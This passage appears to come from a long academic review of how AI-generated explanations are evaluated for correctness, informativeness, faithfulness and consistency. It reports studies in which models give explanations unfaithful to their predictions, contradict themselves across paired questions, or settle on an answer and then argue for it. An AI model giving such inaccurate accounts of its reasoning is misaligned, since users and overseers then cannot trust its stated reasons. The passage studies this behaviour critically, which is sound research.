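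Kumar and Talukdar could test for something like this with their own system, NILE, which writes three explanations for each pair of sentences, one for each label. A second network reads the explanations together with the pair before choosing a label. They built one version with extra training to make the second network check whether an explanation fits the pair, and one without it. They then replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. If the content of the explanations matters to the prediction, accuracy should fall sharply.

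With the extra training, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, about what guessing would achieve. Without it, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so that version's labels mostly didn't depend on the content of the explanations. The five raters accepted nearly the same number of explanations from both versions, 82.4 out of 100 with the extra training and 80.8 without. They accepted 81.4 from a third system, which chose its label without using any explanation. This is direct evidence that ratings of correctness can miss a large difference in how a model uses its explanations.

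Results on other datasets are another reason not to read too much into a model getting both labels and explanations right. When Camburu and colleagues ran the label-first model on MultiNLI, a more varied collection of sentence pairs, it got 57.16% of labels right. But among the correctly labelled items in their sample of 100, only 1.92% of explanations were correct, and most of the rest were nonsense or off-topic, so the explanations did not show what produced the correct labels.

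Camburu's thesis is more careful than the original paper. She defines a correct explanation as a correct argument for the true label and warns readers not to confuse it with a faithful one. At the end of her e-SNLI chapter, she lists as an open question how to verify whether the explanations faithfully describe how the model makes decisions. She still maintains that models that generate correct explanations are more reliable than ones that only predict correct labels. She may be right, but training with explanations hardly improved label accuracy on MultiNLI, which was 57.00% without them.

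### One question for every system

Counting arguments requires an expert and works better for inference than for other tasks. In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) proposed a simpler procedure for tasks that combine images and text, such as deciding whether a photograph supports a sentence. They hoped it would let researchers compare systems across papers.

Raters first solve the task themselves, and the researchers discard their ratings if the raters' own answers are wrong. They then say whether the explanation justifies the answer, given the input. "Yes" counts as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The score is the average over raters and items, usually multiplied by 100. Raters can also tick shortcomings, such as a description that does not match the image. In the original study, three people rated each item. They saw a human explanation alongside the generated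 one, without knowing which was which.

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) used this procedure to evaluate a system called RExC. RExC selects the important parts of the input, retrieves commonsense knowledge about them from a separate model, keeps the most relevant facts and generates an explanation. It then predicts the answer from the input and its internal representation of the explanation. For each model and dataset, the researchers randomly drew 250 items that the model had answered correctly, and two crowdworkers rated each explanation.

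| Dataset | RExC's accuracy | Score, RExC's explanations | Score, human explanations | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 97.2% | 87.3 | 91.6 | 0.72 |
| e-SNLI | 92.9% | 94.9 | 98.1 | 0.76 |
| COSe (commonsense questions) | 83.6% | 87.4 | 84.8 | 0.79 |
| e-SNLI-VE (inference from images) | 80.8% | 81.8 | 90.6 | 0.81 |
| VCR (questions about film scenes) | 79.5% | 80.9 | 95.8 | 0.74 |

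On Landis and Koch's scale, these kappas are substantial or, for e-SNLI-VE, almost perfect. Majumder and colleagues report one kappa per dataset, apparently for all the systems together. Mixing good and bad explanations tends to raise kappa, so raters may have agreed less about RExC's explanations alone.

RExC scored higher than the earlier systems on all five datasets. On e-SNLI, the best earlier system scored 85.3. These comparisons within one study are probably sound, but some of the figures may be unreliable. The score of 98.1 for human explanations on e-SNLI is inconsistent with the other figures for the same explanations. Raters answered "yes" for 94.1% and "no" for 2.7%, which leaves 3.2% for the two weak answers. Even if all of those were "weak yes", the score would be only 96.2.

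On COSe, RExC's explanations scored higher than the human ones only because they got more "weak yes" and fewer "weak no" answers. The human explanations got slightly more "yes" and slightly fewer "no" answers. The human explanations in this dataset are also a weak baseline. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that one incorrect explanation, about rivers flowing through valleys, appears for 529 different questions.

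Comparing systems across papers has not worked well. Both studies rated e-UG, a system by Kayser and colleagues, and it has the same accuracy in both. On VCR, its explanations scored 65.1 in the first study and 75.1 in the second, while the score for human explanations rose from 77.3 to 95.8. e-UG's 10-point rise between studies was larger than RExC's 5.8-point lead over it on VCR. The second study used two raters instead of three and accepted crowdworkers with a lower approval rate on earlier jobs, but it is unclear whether either change caused the higher scores.

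Neither group treats its ratings as evidence of faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues leave faithfulness to future work. Majumder and colleagues equate the quality of an explanation with its plausibility, and they test faithfulness separately, without raters. In one test, removing the parts of the input that mattered most to the explanation reduced the accuracy of the predictions more than removing random parts did. In the other, predictions and explanations became unstable at about the same level of added noise. RExC passed both tests. Majumder and colleagues call these tests necessary conditions for faithfulness and note that no sufficient ones exist. Passing them suggests that the explanation and the prediction depend on the same parts of the input, but not that the explanation gives the actual reason for the prediction.

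### The explanations nobody rated

All of these studies leave out explanations of wrong answers, either by not rating them or by not counting them. Camburu and colleagues reason that the explanation depends on the predicted label, so a model that predicts the wrong label would not produce a correct explanation. Kayser and colleagues assume "for now", as a simplification, that an explanation is always false when it justifies an incorrect answer. Majumder and colleagues follow Kayser and colleagues' procedure.

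If correctness means justifying the right answer, explanations of wrong answers are false almost by definition, and grading them would be a waste of time. But readers usually don't know whether an answer is right, which is often why they want an explanation. An explanation of a wrong answer could help them by exposing the mistake, for instance by citing something they can see is false, or harm them by making the answer convincing. Both kinds are "false" in Kayser and colleagues' sense, and a study that skips them cannot show which kind a model tends to produce.

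RExC answers 20.5% of VCR questions wrongly, or 205 out of every 1,000. For its correct answers, raters said "yes" to 67.7% of the explanations. If they would say "yes" just as often to its explanations of wrong answers, about 139 of those 205 errors come with an explanation that a reader would fully accept. If they would say "yes" to only 5%, the number is about 10. RExC's score would be 80.9 in either case.

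The restriction also favors weak models. An older system, PJ-X, got only 39% of VCR questions right, but its explanations scored 73.9 in Majumder and colleagues' study, close to the 75.1 for e-UG, which got 69.8% right. Kayser and colleagues anticipated this problem and defined an overall score as accuracy multiplied by the explanation score. By that measure, PJ-X would have about 29 and e-UG about 52. This is fairer, but it gives every explanation of a wrong answer a zero without anyone reading it.

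Camburu and colleagues print a few explanations of wrong labels. For the three men in hoods, the label-first model predicted "neutral" and generated the explanation that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean the men are posing for a picture. The researchers scored this 0, though they call the explanation correct in itself. A reader who compared it with the premise could notice that it leaves out the camera and begin to doubt the answer. The model with attention also predicted "neutral", but its explanation was that facing a camera is not the same as posing. That is a reasonable point, and it might well persuade a reader that the official label is wrong.

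Camburu and colleagues write that the label-first network classified the pair as neutral because it omitted the camera. But in that model the classifier chooses the label before the generator writes the explanation. The classifier may have failed to use the camera, or it may have used it and still predicted "neutral", in which case only the generator left it out.

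## Informativeness in explanations of fact-checking verdicts

Raters need to know the right answer to judge whether an explanation is correct, but researchers can measure informativeness by hiding the answer and seeing whether raters can recover it from the explanation. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) did this with political claims in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, showing raters only a claim and an explanation and asking them to supply the verdict.

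### Three sources of explanations

The claims come from PolitiFact, a website that rates statements on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Its reports average about 900 words in this dataset, and each comes with a justification of about 90 words summarizing the reasons for the verdict. The researchers who compiled the dataset had removed any sentence containing a word identical or similar to the verdict. Otherwise, raters could often have copied the answer.

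Atanasova and colleagues compared these human justifications with the output of two models. The extractive model takes the claim and the report as input and picks four sentences from the report. It was trained on the sentences in each report that overlapped most with the human justification. The joint model also picks four sentences, but it learns to predict the verdict at the same time, and the two tasks share part of the network. Both models select sentences instead of writing them, so their explanations are not strictly generated text. They also start from a professional's finished report, which makes their task much easier than explaining a verdict from raw evidence.

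One claim was that Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress and had missed nearly 17% of House votes in one quarter of 2012. PolitiFact rated it mostly true. The extractive model picked sentences giving the median for absences (2.5%) and the average for the state's delegation (2.53%), and its explanation ended with a question about whether Moore was the most absent member. The joint model included the statement that her missed votes easily put her at the top of the delegation. Both explanations contain figures that are not in the claim, but only the joint model's answers the question.

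### Supplying the verdict

Each rater labelled 80 explanations, and two raters labelled each explanation. They could answer true or false, or say that they had too little information. They also tried PolitiFact's six-step scale, but struggled to tell the steps apart, so the main results use the simpler question:

| Outcome | Human justification | Extractive model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
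| Both raters gave the correct verdict | 0.403 | 0.237 | 0.300 |
| Both said the information was insufficient | 0.065 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Both gave the same wrong verdict | 0.064 | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| The raters disagreed | 0.468 | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.269 | 0.399 | 0.345 |

A verdict counts as correct if it matches PolitiFact's. The human justifications did best, but even these professionally written summaries led both raters to the correct verdict only 40% of the time, and 21% of the time on the six-step scale.

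Atanasova and colleagues conclude that learning to predict verdicts makes a model's explanations more informative. This may be true, but the evidence is weak. The reported percentages fit a total of 80 explanations per model, so the joint model led both raters to the correct verdict 24 times and the extractive model 19 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The human justifications' lead over the extractive model is more credible, especially because raters found the information insufficient about 5 times with the human justifications and about 20 times with the extractive model's explanations.

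The explanations that led both raters to the same wrong verdict are arguably the worst failures, because a reader who is convinced, unlike one who finds the explanation insufficient, has no reason to look for more evidence. When both raters chose true or both chose false, they were wrong for 14% of the human justifications, 23% of the joint model's explanations and 32% of the extractive model's.

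### Why the human justifications divided the raters

The most informative explanations drew the most disagreement. Atanasova and colleagues call this surprising and offer no reason, but their figures suggest one. Two raters who learn nothing from an explanation can easily agree that it is uninformative. The raters did so for a quarter of the extractive model's explanations, but for only 6.5% of the human justifications. If we set these cases aside, the raters agreed on a verdict for 50% of the human justifications, 48% of the joint model's explanations and 47% of the extractive model's. The models' apparent advantage in agreement therefore comes from explanations from which neither rater learned anything.

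Skewed ratings don't explain why raters agreed only about half the time when at least one of them thought there was enough information to judge. The kappas and observed agreement imply a chance agreement of 33% to 36%, which is about as low as it can be with three possible answers.

A likelier reason is that many political claims are neither simply true nor simply false. PolitiFact gave a half-true rating to the claim that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident was in 1969. According to the justification, the nation's largest blowout did happen that year, but calling it the last major spill is "not factually correct" and singling it out "makes no sense". A reader who has to choose between true and false could go by the concession or the criticism, and a half-true claim has no obvious right answer. Human justifications probably include both sides more often than four extracted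 sentences do, because their writers are defending a mixed verdict. Removing the sentences that name the verdict may also have removed the writer's own view of how the two sides balance.

That clean-up may have ruined some justifications. Another claim, also rated half true, was that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The justification retains only a question about how accurate the speaker's numbers were and a restatement of his claim. The joint model did better here because it selected a sentence that gave the number of cancelled trial modifications as 699,924, slightly more than half.

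Chance may also partly explain the low kappa for the human justifications. The raters disagreed on about 36 of 77 human justifications and 32 of 80 explanations from the extractive model, which is not a large difference. Either way, the low kappa is not evidence that the human justifications were uninformative.

### The companion ranking study

In a separate study, three raters ranked the human justification and the two models' explanations for each of 40 claims. They did not know which was which, and they could give ties. Coverage meant that the explanation included every point that mattered to the fact check. Non-redundancy meant that it had nothing repeated or irrelevant, and non-contradiction that nothing in it contradicted the claim or the fact check. The table gives the average rank, where 1 is best, and Krippendorff's alpha:

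| Criterion | Human justification | Extractive model | Joint model | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.48 | 1.89 | 1.68 | 0.26 |
| Non-redundancy | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 0.18 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.48 | −0.1 |
| Overall quality | 1.58 | 2.03 | 1.90 | 0.32 |

All four alphas are far below the 0.67 that Krippendorff's rule requires even for tentative conclusions. Atanasova and colleagues think this is partly because raters differed in how readily they gave ties. The individual averages support this explanation. On non-contradiction, one rater's average ranks were all between 1.03 and 1.18, so this rater must have put nearly everything in first place.

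As in Schuff and colleagues' study, averages can be informative even when individual ratings are unreliable, provided that different raters produce the same ranking. For coverage, all three raters on average ranked the human justifications first, the joint model second and the extractive model third. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the human justifications covered the most, and that the joint model probably covered somewhat more than the extractive one.

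The other comparisons between the two models are much weaker. The joint model led by 0.13 on overall quality, but one of the three raters preferred the extractive model. The gap on non-redundancy was only 0.04.

Raters agreed less than expected by chance on non-contradiction, so no conclusions can be drawn from those ranks. One rater put the human justifications last on this criterion, while the other two put them first. The wording of the definition may explain the disagreement. A good justification of the verdict "false" has to contradict the claim, so a rater who took the definition literally would have marked it down.

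Raters ranked the joint model's explanations higher for coverage, but the extractive model's explanations shared slightly more words with the human justifications (35.70 against 35.13 on ROUGE-1, an automatic measure of word overlap). As with the BLEU scores on e-SNLI, similarity to a human explanation is a poor predictor of how raters judge the content.

### A verdict or new information

Raters in other studies judge directly how much an explanation adds. In *Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths*, models generated explanations of why a statement defies common sense. Five raters compared the new system's explanations with those of each rival system, using 100 pairs per rival, and chose the one with more new information that helped to explain the statement. Against GPT-2, an early language model, the new system won 34% of the comparisons, lost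 15% and tied the rest. Agreement between raters on informativeness, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.433.

This question can rank explanations in the opposite order from the labelling task, as with the empty restatement in the truck example. For the statement that a school was open for summer, a neural model wrote "The school wasn't open for summer", while a human explained that summertime is typically vacation time for schools. The model's explanation reveals the answer but adds no new information. The human explanation does add information, though it leaves some doubt about the answer because some schools do open in summer.

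The same can happen when both explanations give a real reason. For the statement that a man eats his chips with toothpaste, GPT-2's explanation was that toothpaste is not edible, and the new system's was that it is used to clean teeth. The paper presents the second as more informative because it gives toothpaste's purpose, but the first shows more directly what is wrong with the statement.

The labelling task rewards any text that reveals the verdict, even if it is otherwise uninformative, so its results depend heavily on how well the researchers remove these clues. Asking raters about new information avoids this problem, but they then have to discount facts that don't help. In the Moore example, the delegation's average of 2.53% is new and sounds relevant, but it doesn't show who was absent most.

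The kappa of 0.433 for choosing between two texts is higher than any of those for the labelling task, where raters had to work out a verdict. This doesn't make the choice a better measure, because agreement on it does not show that the chosen text would help anyone reach the right verdict.

### Informative about the claim, silent about the model

Neither method tests whether an explanation gives any information about the model. Two of the three sources in the labelling study had no prediction to explain, since PolitiFact's writers were defending their own verdicts and the extractive model only picks sentences. The writers' justifications still got the best results with no model involved, so the test measures what a text conveys about the claim.

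The joint model does predict verdicts, though not very well. Its macro F1 score, which averages accuracy-like scores over the six possible verdicts, was 0.323 out of 1. But Atanasova and colleagues compared the raters' answers with PolitiFact's verdict, not the model's. Suppose the model wrongly predicts "false" for a true claim, but its four-sentence explanation leads both raters to answer "true". This would count as a success, even though the explanation supports the opposite of the model's prediction.

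Comparing the raters' answers with the model's own verdicts would fix that problem, but it wouldn't show how the model reached those verdicts. The joint model can draw on the whole report when it predicts, not just the four sentences it chooses for the explanation. Its verdict on the oil spill could therefore depend on a sentence that the explanation leaves out, and the explanation would be just as informative about oil spills.

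### The same criteria in 2025 and 2026

Sun's July 2026 Copenhagen thesis includes two studies, published in 2025 and 2026, that reuse these ranking criteria with small changes. Both also measure faithfulness without raters, so readers can check whether the two kinds of score correlate.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, tried to make explanations more faithful by finding the parts of the input that mattered most to a model's label and using them to guide the explanation generator. They tested guidance by single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Three doctoral students then scored 100 explanations from each version from 1 to 7.

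For the faithfulness test, the researchers inserted random adjectives into the input. If an adjective changed the label but the new explanation didn't mention it, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. These are the results on e-SNLI for the version of the system that the students rated:

| Guidance | Unfaithful explanations | Coverage | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89% | 6.72 | 6.28 |
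| Single words | 11.28% | 6.74 | 6.06 |
| Pairs of words | 10.67% | 6.75 | 6.37 |
| Pairs of phrases | 12.05% | 6.67 | 6.26 |

All three kinds of guidance reduced unfaithful explanations by more than a quarter. Coverage hardly changed, which is unsurprising because the scores were already close to the maximum of 7. Overall quality rose for one kind of guidance and fell for the other two, although a fall from 6.28 to 6.26 is too small to matter.

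The contrast is sharper on a set of commonsense questions, where guidance by single words reduced the share of unfaithful explanations from 24.80% to 21.99%, but coverage fell from 5.66 to 5.08 and overall quality from 5.53 to 5.20. The students agreed only weakly on overall quality, so small differences deserve little weight here too.

The instructions help to explain why the scores don't rise and fall together. The students were told to judge overall quality by grammar, readability and clarity, none of which depends on how the model chose its label. Yuan and colleagues do define coverage by the points that contribute to the label prediction, but the students couldn't tell from the instructions which points those were for the model, so they could only judge which points ought to matter.

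Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, studied explanations of why a fact-checking model is unsure of its verdict. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, and the explanation describes where they agree or conflict. The researchers compared a plain prompt with two guided versions. One listed relevant phrases in the prompt, and the other also steered the model's attention towards those phrases as it wrote.

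Twelve people recruited online ranked 120 explanations for 40 claims. Each person saw 10 claims with three explanations apiece, so every claim had three raters. They ranked the explanations on helpfulness, coverage, non-redundancy, consistency (not contradicting the claim or the fact check) and overall quality. Agreement was very low. Of the 20 reported values of Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, 18 are below 0.16.

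Sun and colleagues report that participants ranked a guided explanation first about twice as often as a plain one, but two of the three explanations were guided, so random ranking would produce the same ratio. For overall quality, guided explanations came first 67.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% expected by chance. The figures for the other criteria were between 72% and 76%. With just 120 rankings, chance could produce anything up to about 75%, and only non-redundancy, at 76.2%, slightly exceeds that.

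To measure faithfulness, the researchers again inserted words and calculated the correlation between how much a word changed the model's uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it. For the model whose explanations the participants ranked, the correlations on the two datasets were −0.028 and −0.080 with the plain prompt, 0.006 and 0.089 with the listed phrases, and 0.033 and 0.102 with steering. Steering produced the most faithful explanations by this measure, but its correlations were still weak.

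The researchers describe a mild trade-off, since participants ranked the steered explanations slightly worse on overall quality than those with listed phrases (an average rank of 1.925 against 1.908, where lower is better). Over 120 rankings, that is a difference of two places. The steered explanations ranked slightly better on helpfulness, coverage and non-redundancy. Sun writes in a summary of the study that participants found the version with listed phrases more helpful, but its average rank for helpfulness was slightly worse (1.892 against 1.867 for steering). The study therefore gives little reason to think that more faithful explanations are less plausible to readers. It suggests that measured faithfulness can improve without raters noticing much difference.

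Besides a 2026 user study of how people use evidence and explanations, the thesis has one more piece of evidence on this point. Sun and co-workers trained models to score better on particular measures of faithfulness for reasoning text, the steps a model writes before its final answer, and then read samples by hand. Training on some measures made the reasoning visibly more consistent with the answer, while training on others changed the text much less. Sun concludes that perceived plausibility and measured faithfulness "need not improve together".

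This was an informal check, not a rating study, and the measures often disagreed, so a better score on one measure does not prove that a text is more faithful. But the conclusion is modest, and the ratings in the two explanation studies are consistent with it.

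## Consistency between an explanation and its prediction

Rating studies rarely measure an explanation's consistency with the prediction separately, partly because many of them leave out wrong predictions. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) measured it without raters, by calculating how much an explanation raises or lowers the model's confidence in its label.

The task was to decide whether a hotel or product review is truthful or deceptive. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 cited a hotel review's very positive language to explain both why the review was truthful and why it was deceptive. A rater who saw only one of these explanations might well have accepted it, even though a reason that fits both answers can't explain why a model chose one of them.

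### Weight of evidence

Their measure is based on weight of evidence, which is how much a piece of evidence supports or counts against a hypothesis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to Peirce in 1878 and credit I. J. Good with popularizing it. Weight of evidence is calculated using odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. If learning that a patient has a fever doubles the odds of flu, the weight of evidence is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether flu is common or rare.

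For an explanation, the hypothesis is the model's predicted label and the evidence is the explanation. Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.6 from the review alone and 0.9 once it has also read the explanation. The odds rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is a sixfold increase:

weight of evidence = ln(9 / 1.5) = ln 6 ≈ 1.79

An explanation's score is positive if it supports the label and negative if it supports the other label. With two labels, its score for one is the negative of its score for the other, so it can't score above zero for both. If the remark about positive language fits both labels equally well, it scores 0.

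Bayes' rule gives the same number from the opposite direction, by comparing how likely the explanation is under each label. In the example, the explanation is six times as likely if the label is "truthful". Zhao and Daumé start from this version. In their formula, M is the probability that the model assigns, q is the question including the review, a is the predicted label, ¬a is the other label and e is the explanation:

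C(e) = log [ M(e | q, a) / M(e | q, ¬a) ]

To estimate the two terms, a researcher prompts the model to explain each label in turn and multiplies together the probabilities it assigns to the successive words of the same explanation. Zhao and Daumé decided against this in their experiments, because probabilities of whole texts are less reliable than probabilities of labels and depend on the length of the text. They used the other version instead:

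C′(e) = log [ odds(a | q, e) / odds(a | q) ]

Here odds(a | q) is the probability that the model gives its label from the review alone, divided by the probability that it gives the other label. To find odds(a | q, e), the researchers prompt the model with the review followed by the explanation, introduced as an analysis, and measure the probabilities of the two labels.

C measures how much more likely the model is to write the explanation given its own label than given the other label. C′ measures whether the model assigns its label a higher probability when given the explanation. The two versions agree only if the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule across prompts, which isn't guaranteed for a language model.

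### Most explanations scored below zero

Zhao and Daumé tested Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5, three fairly small models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Some did little better than guessing at first, so the researchers trained all three on labelled reviews, which brought them to F1 scores of 93% to 94%.

They count an explanation as inconsistent if it scores below 0 and as consistent if it scores above 2, meaning it multiplies the odds by at least 7.4. The cut-off of 2 is a rule of thumb from Good, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention as a way to choose which evidence to display. The explanation in the worked example scores 1.79, just below this cut-off.

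By this standard, 85.6% of Mistral's explanations were inconsistent, as were 75.4% of Llama-2's and 61.7% of Yi-1.5's. The paper's abstract gives this as "more than 62%". A merely vague explanation would score about 0, but the inconsistent ones scored below 0 because they made the model less confident in the label they were supposed to justify.

A fall in confidence can be harmless, however. The lowest average score was −6.5, for Mistral on product reviews. A model whose confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.94 would get this score and still give the same answer. The researchers had trained the models to answer from the review alone, so extreme confidence is likely, and perhaps any unfamiliar text after the review would have reduced it. The paper reports no scores for neutral text, which would have shown how large this effect is.

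Even a faithful explanation could score close to 0, because the model has already read the review when it first gives a label. An explanation that accurately lists the details the model relied on contains nothing new, so it is unlikely to raise the model's confidence.

The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé tried three versions and call the results relatively robust, but for Mistral the rank correlation between two of the versions was only about 0.27. This means that about 64% of pairs of explanations were in the same order under both prompts, compared with 50% by chance.

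Zhao and Daumé did not check their measure against human judgements. They argue that human evaluation is too expensive at scale and that people confuse faithfulness with plausibility. That confusion is a good reason not to ask people about faithfulness, but a weaker reason not to ask them about consistency, because a reader can judge whether a text supports a label without knowing anything about the model.

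*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) used a check of that kind, testing whether the text of an explanation entails its label. More than 96% of its models' explanations of hate-speech labels passed, and GPT-4o-mini and one of the paper's authors agreed on the judgements with a kappa of 0.92. The models and the task were different, so this doesn't refute the figure of 62%, but the gap is so wide that the two methods are probably measuring different things.

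### Training models to be consistent

Zhao and Daumé then used their score to train the models. For each review, a model wrote 80 explanations of its label. The researchers paired some of the highest-scoring explanations with some of the lowest-scoring ones and applied direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the preferred text in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The average scores rose in every case:

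| Model | Hotel reviews, before | Hotel reviews, after | Product reviews, before | Product reviews, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | −4.4 | −1.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 0.1 |

The paper reports these gains as percentages of the starting score's size, ranging from 43.1% to 292.3%. The 43.1% is Mistral's rise from −6.5 to −3.7, which left its average explanation still counting against its label. The 292.3% is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1. Llama-2 gained more points on the same reviews (6.6), but its percentage gain was only 169% because its starting score was further from zero. The gains in points are easier to interpret. Only two of the six averages ended above 2.

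Zhao and Daumé tested whether the new explanations were also more faithful by measuring how well they helped other models imitate the original one. A student model trained on 10 or 20 reviews, each with the original model's label and an explanation, then predicted the original model's labels for new reviews without explanations. The idea is that a faithful explanation contains information about how the original model decides, so students should learn more from it.

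Students did better with the consistency-trained explanations in all six comparisons. The paper's "up to 9.7%" is a rise of 9.7 points in F1, from 75.5 to 85.2, for Yi-1.5 on product reviews. The other gains were between 1.5 and 5.1 points. The 9.7 figure is uncertain because it averages gains of 5.5 points for students with 20 reviews and 13.9 points for students with 10, and the scores of students with 10 varied widely between training runs.

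These gains may have little to do with faithfulness. The original models were nearly always right, so a student that gets better at spotting fake reviews will match them more often. An explanation could teach it to do that without describing how the original model decides. One control is to substitute another model's explanation of the same answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did this in a different kind of test and found that a model's own explanations were more helpful for predicting its behaviour, but Zhao and Daumé report no such comparison.

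Improving one measure of faithfulness may also fail to improve others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, used four measures based on altering a model's reasoning text and observing how its answer changes. Training on one measure improved another in only 96 of 144 cases.

### When an explanation gives away the label

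Zhao and Daumé print two pairs of explanations from before and after the training. The earlier ones start with the reasons, while the later ones first restate the label, as in "The review is truthful for the following reasons". A model that reads this sentence could well become more confident in "truthful", whatever reasons follow. Two examples can't show how much of the improvement came from restating the label, and one of the later explanations still scored −0.6. But nothing in the measure prevents restatement from raising the score. The empty restatement in the truck example, for instance, is perfectly consistent with "entailment".

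In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say that an explanation leaks if an observer can work out the model's output from the explanation alone. Their observer was T5, a language model they trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. Leakage can make an uninformative explanation look helpful, but they don't regard it as a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and about 97% for e-SNLI.

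To adjust for leakage, the researchers have the observer predict each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both together. Explanations that let the observer predict the output without the input go into a leaking group, and the rest go into a non-leaking group. Within each group, they calculate how much adding the explanation to the input improves the observer's accuracy. The final score is the unweighted average of the two improvements.

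Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 explanations leak, and that these raise the observer's accuracy from 80% to 99%. The other 100 lower it from 70% to 60%. Over all 1,000, accuracy rises by 16.1 points, but the adjusted score is only (19 − 10) / 2 = 4.5.

The adjustment made a large difference for commonsense questions. With explanations from a model that answers first and then explains, the observer predicted the output 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for the humans. The best system had an adjusted score of 10.3. Like NILE, it writes an explanation for every possible answer before choosing one.

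The adjustment is only partial, because an explanation that merely restates the output still earns credit within the leaking group whenever the observer could not have guessed the output from the input. The roughly 3% of human explanations in e-SNLI that don't leak determine half of the score.

Hase and colleagues compared their measure with human judgements. Three of them took T5's place as the observer for 600 items. Their results correlated fairly well with T5's on which explanations leaked (0.53), but less well on which ones helped (0.29).

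Crowdworkers also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose with leakage but not with the adjusted score. On e-SNLI, leaking explanations averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. On commonsense questions, the averages were 2.58 and 2.44. These differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that raters somewhat prefer explanations that make the answer obvious, even when those explanations don't help anyone predict what the model will do.

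### Contradictory explanations of different inputs

An explanation can support its own label and still conflict with what the same model writes about another input. *Make Up Your Mind!*, by Camburu and colleagues, presents a search procedure that finds such conflicts in an explain-then-predict model trained on e-SNLI.

They first trained a network to work backwards from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation. For each explanation the model gave, they wrote contradictory versions, either by deleting a "not" or by switching to a template for another label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep". The backwards network turned each contradictory version into a new hypothesis, and the researchers ran the original model on it with the same premise. They counted a success only if the model's new explanation matched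 one of the contradictory versions word for word.

In one case, the premise is that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Each explanation supports its own label. Raters would probably give the explanation for "entailment" the highest rating, and they would not see the other explanation in a study that leaves out wrong predictions.

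After allowing for unrealistic hypotheses, the researchers estimated that the search succeeded on 4.51% of test items, finding about 443 distinct contradictions. The true number is probably higher, since the search requires exact matches and never tries adding a "not". Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2025) reports that training on consistent examples improved consistency across related questions by a relative 10.0%.

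Newer models also contradict themselves, even when no one searches for inputs that make them do so. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions and examined their reasoning text. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no when the places were swapped, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

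Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of opposite questions only if the model was much less accurate on one than on the other, and if the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of pairs counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, both since superseded. The researchers think the models often lean towards an answer first and then find an argument for it, but they acknowledge that a change of wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts.

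### What consistency can show

Inconsistency is evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't always show what. As in the dog and husky example, either the explanation or the decision may be at fault. If an explanation lowers the model's confidence in its own label, the explanation may be poor, but the prompt or the model's initial overconfidence could also be responsible. Zhao and Daumé's claim that inconsistent explanations must logically be unfaithful is therefore too strong for a score that depends on the explanation, the prompt and the model's initial confidence.

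Consistency is much weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a model can justify almost any label. Nghiem and colleagues had models explain incorrect labels to produce bad examples for training. Zhao and Daumé went further and trained a model to write whatever most raises the original model's confidence in a label that the original model has already chosen. An explanation written afterwards can still be true, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out, but its consistency with the label can't show that it is.

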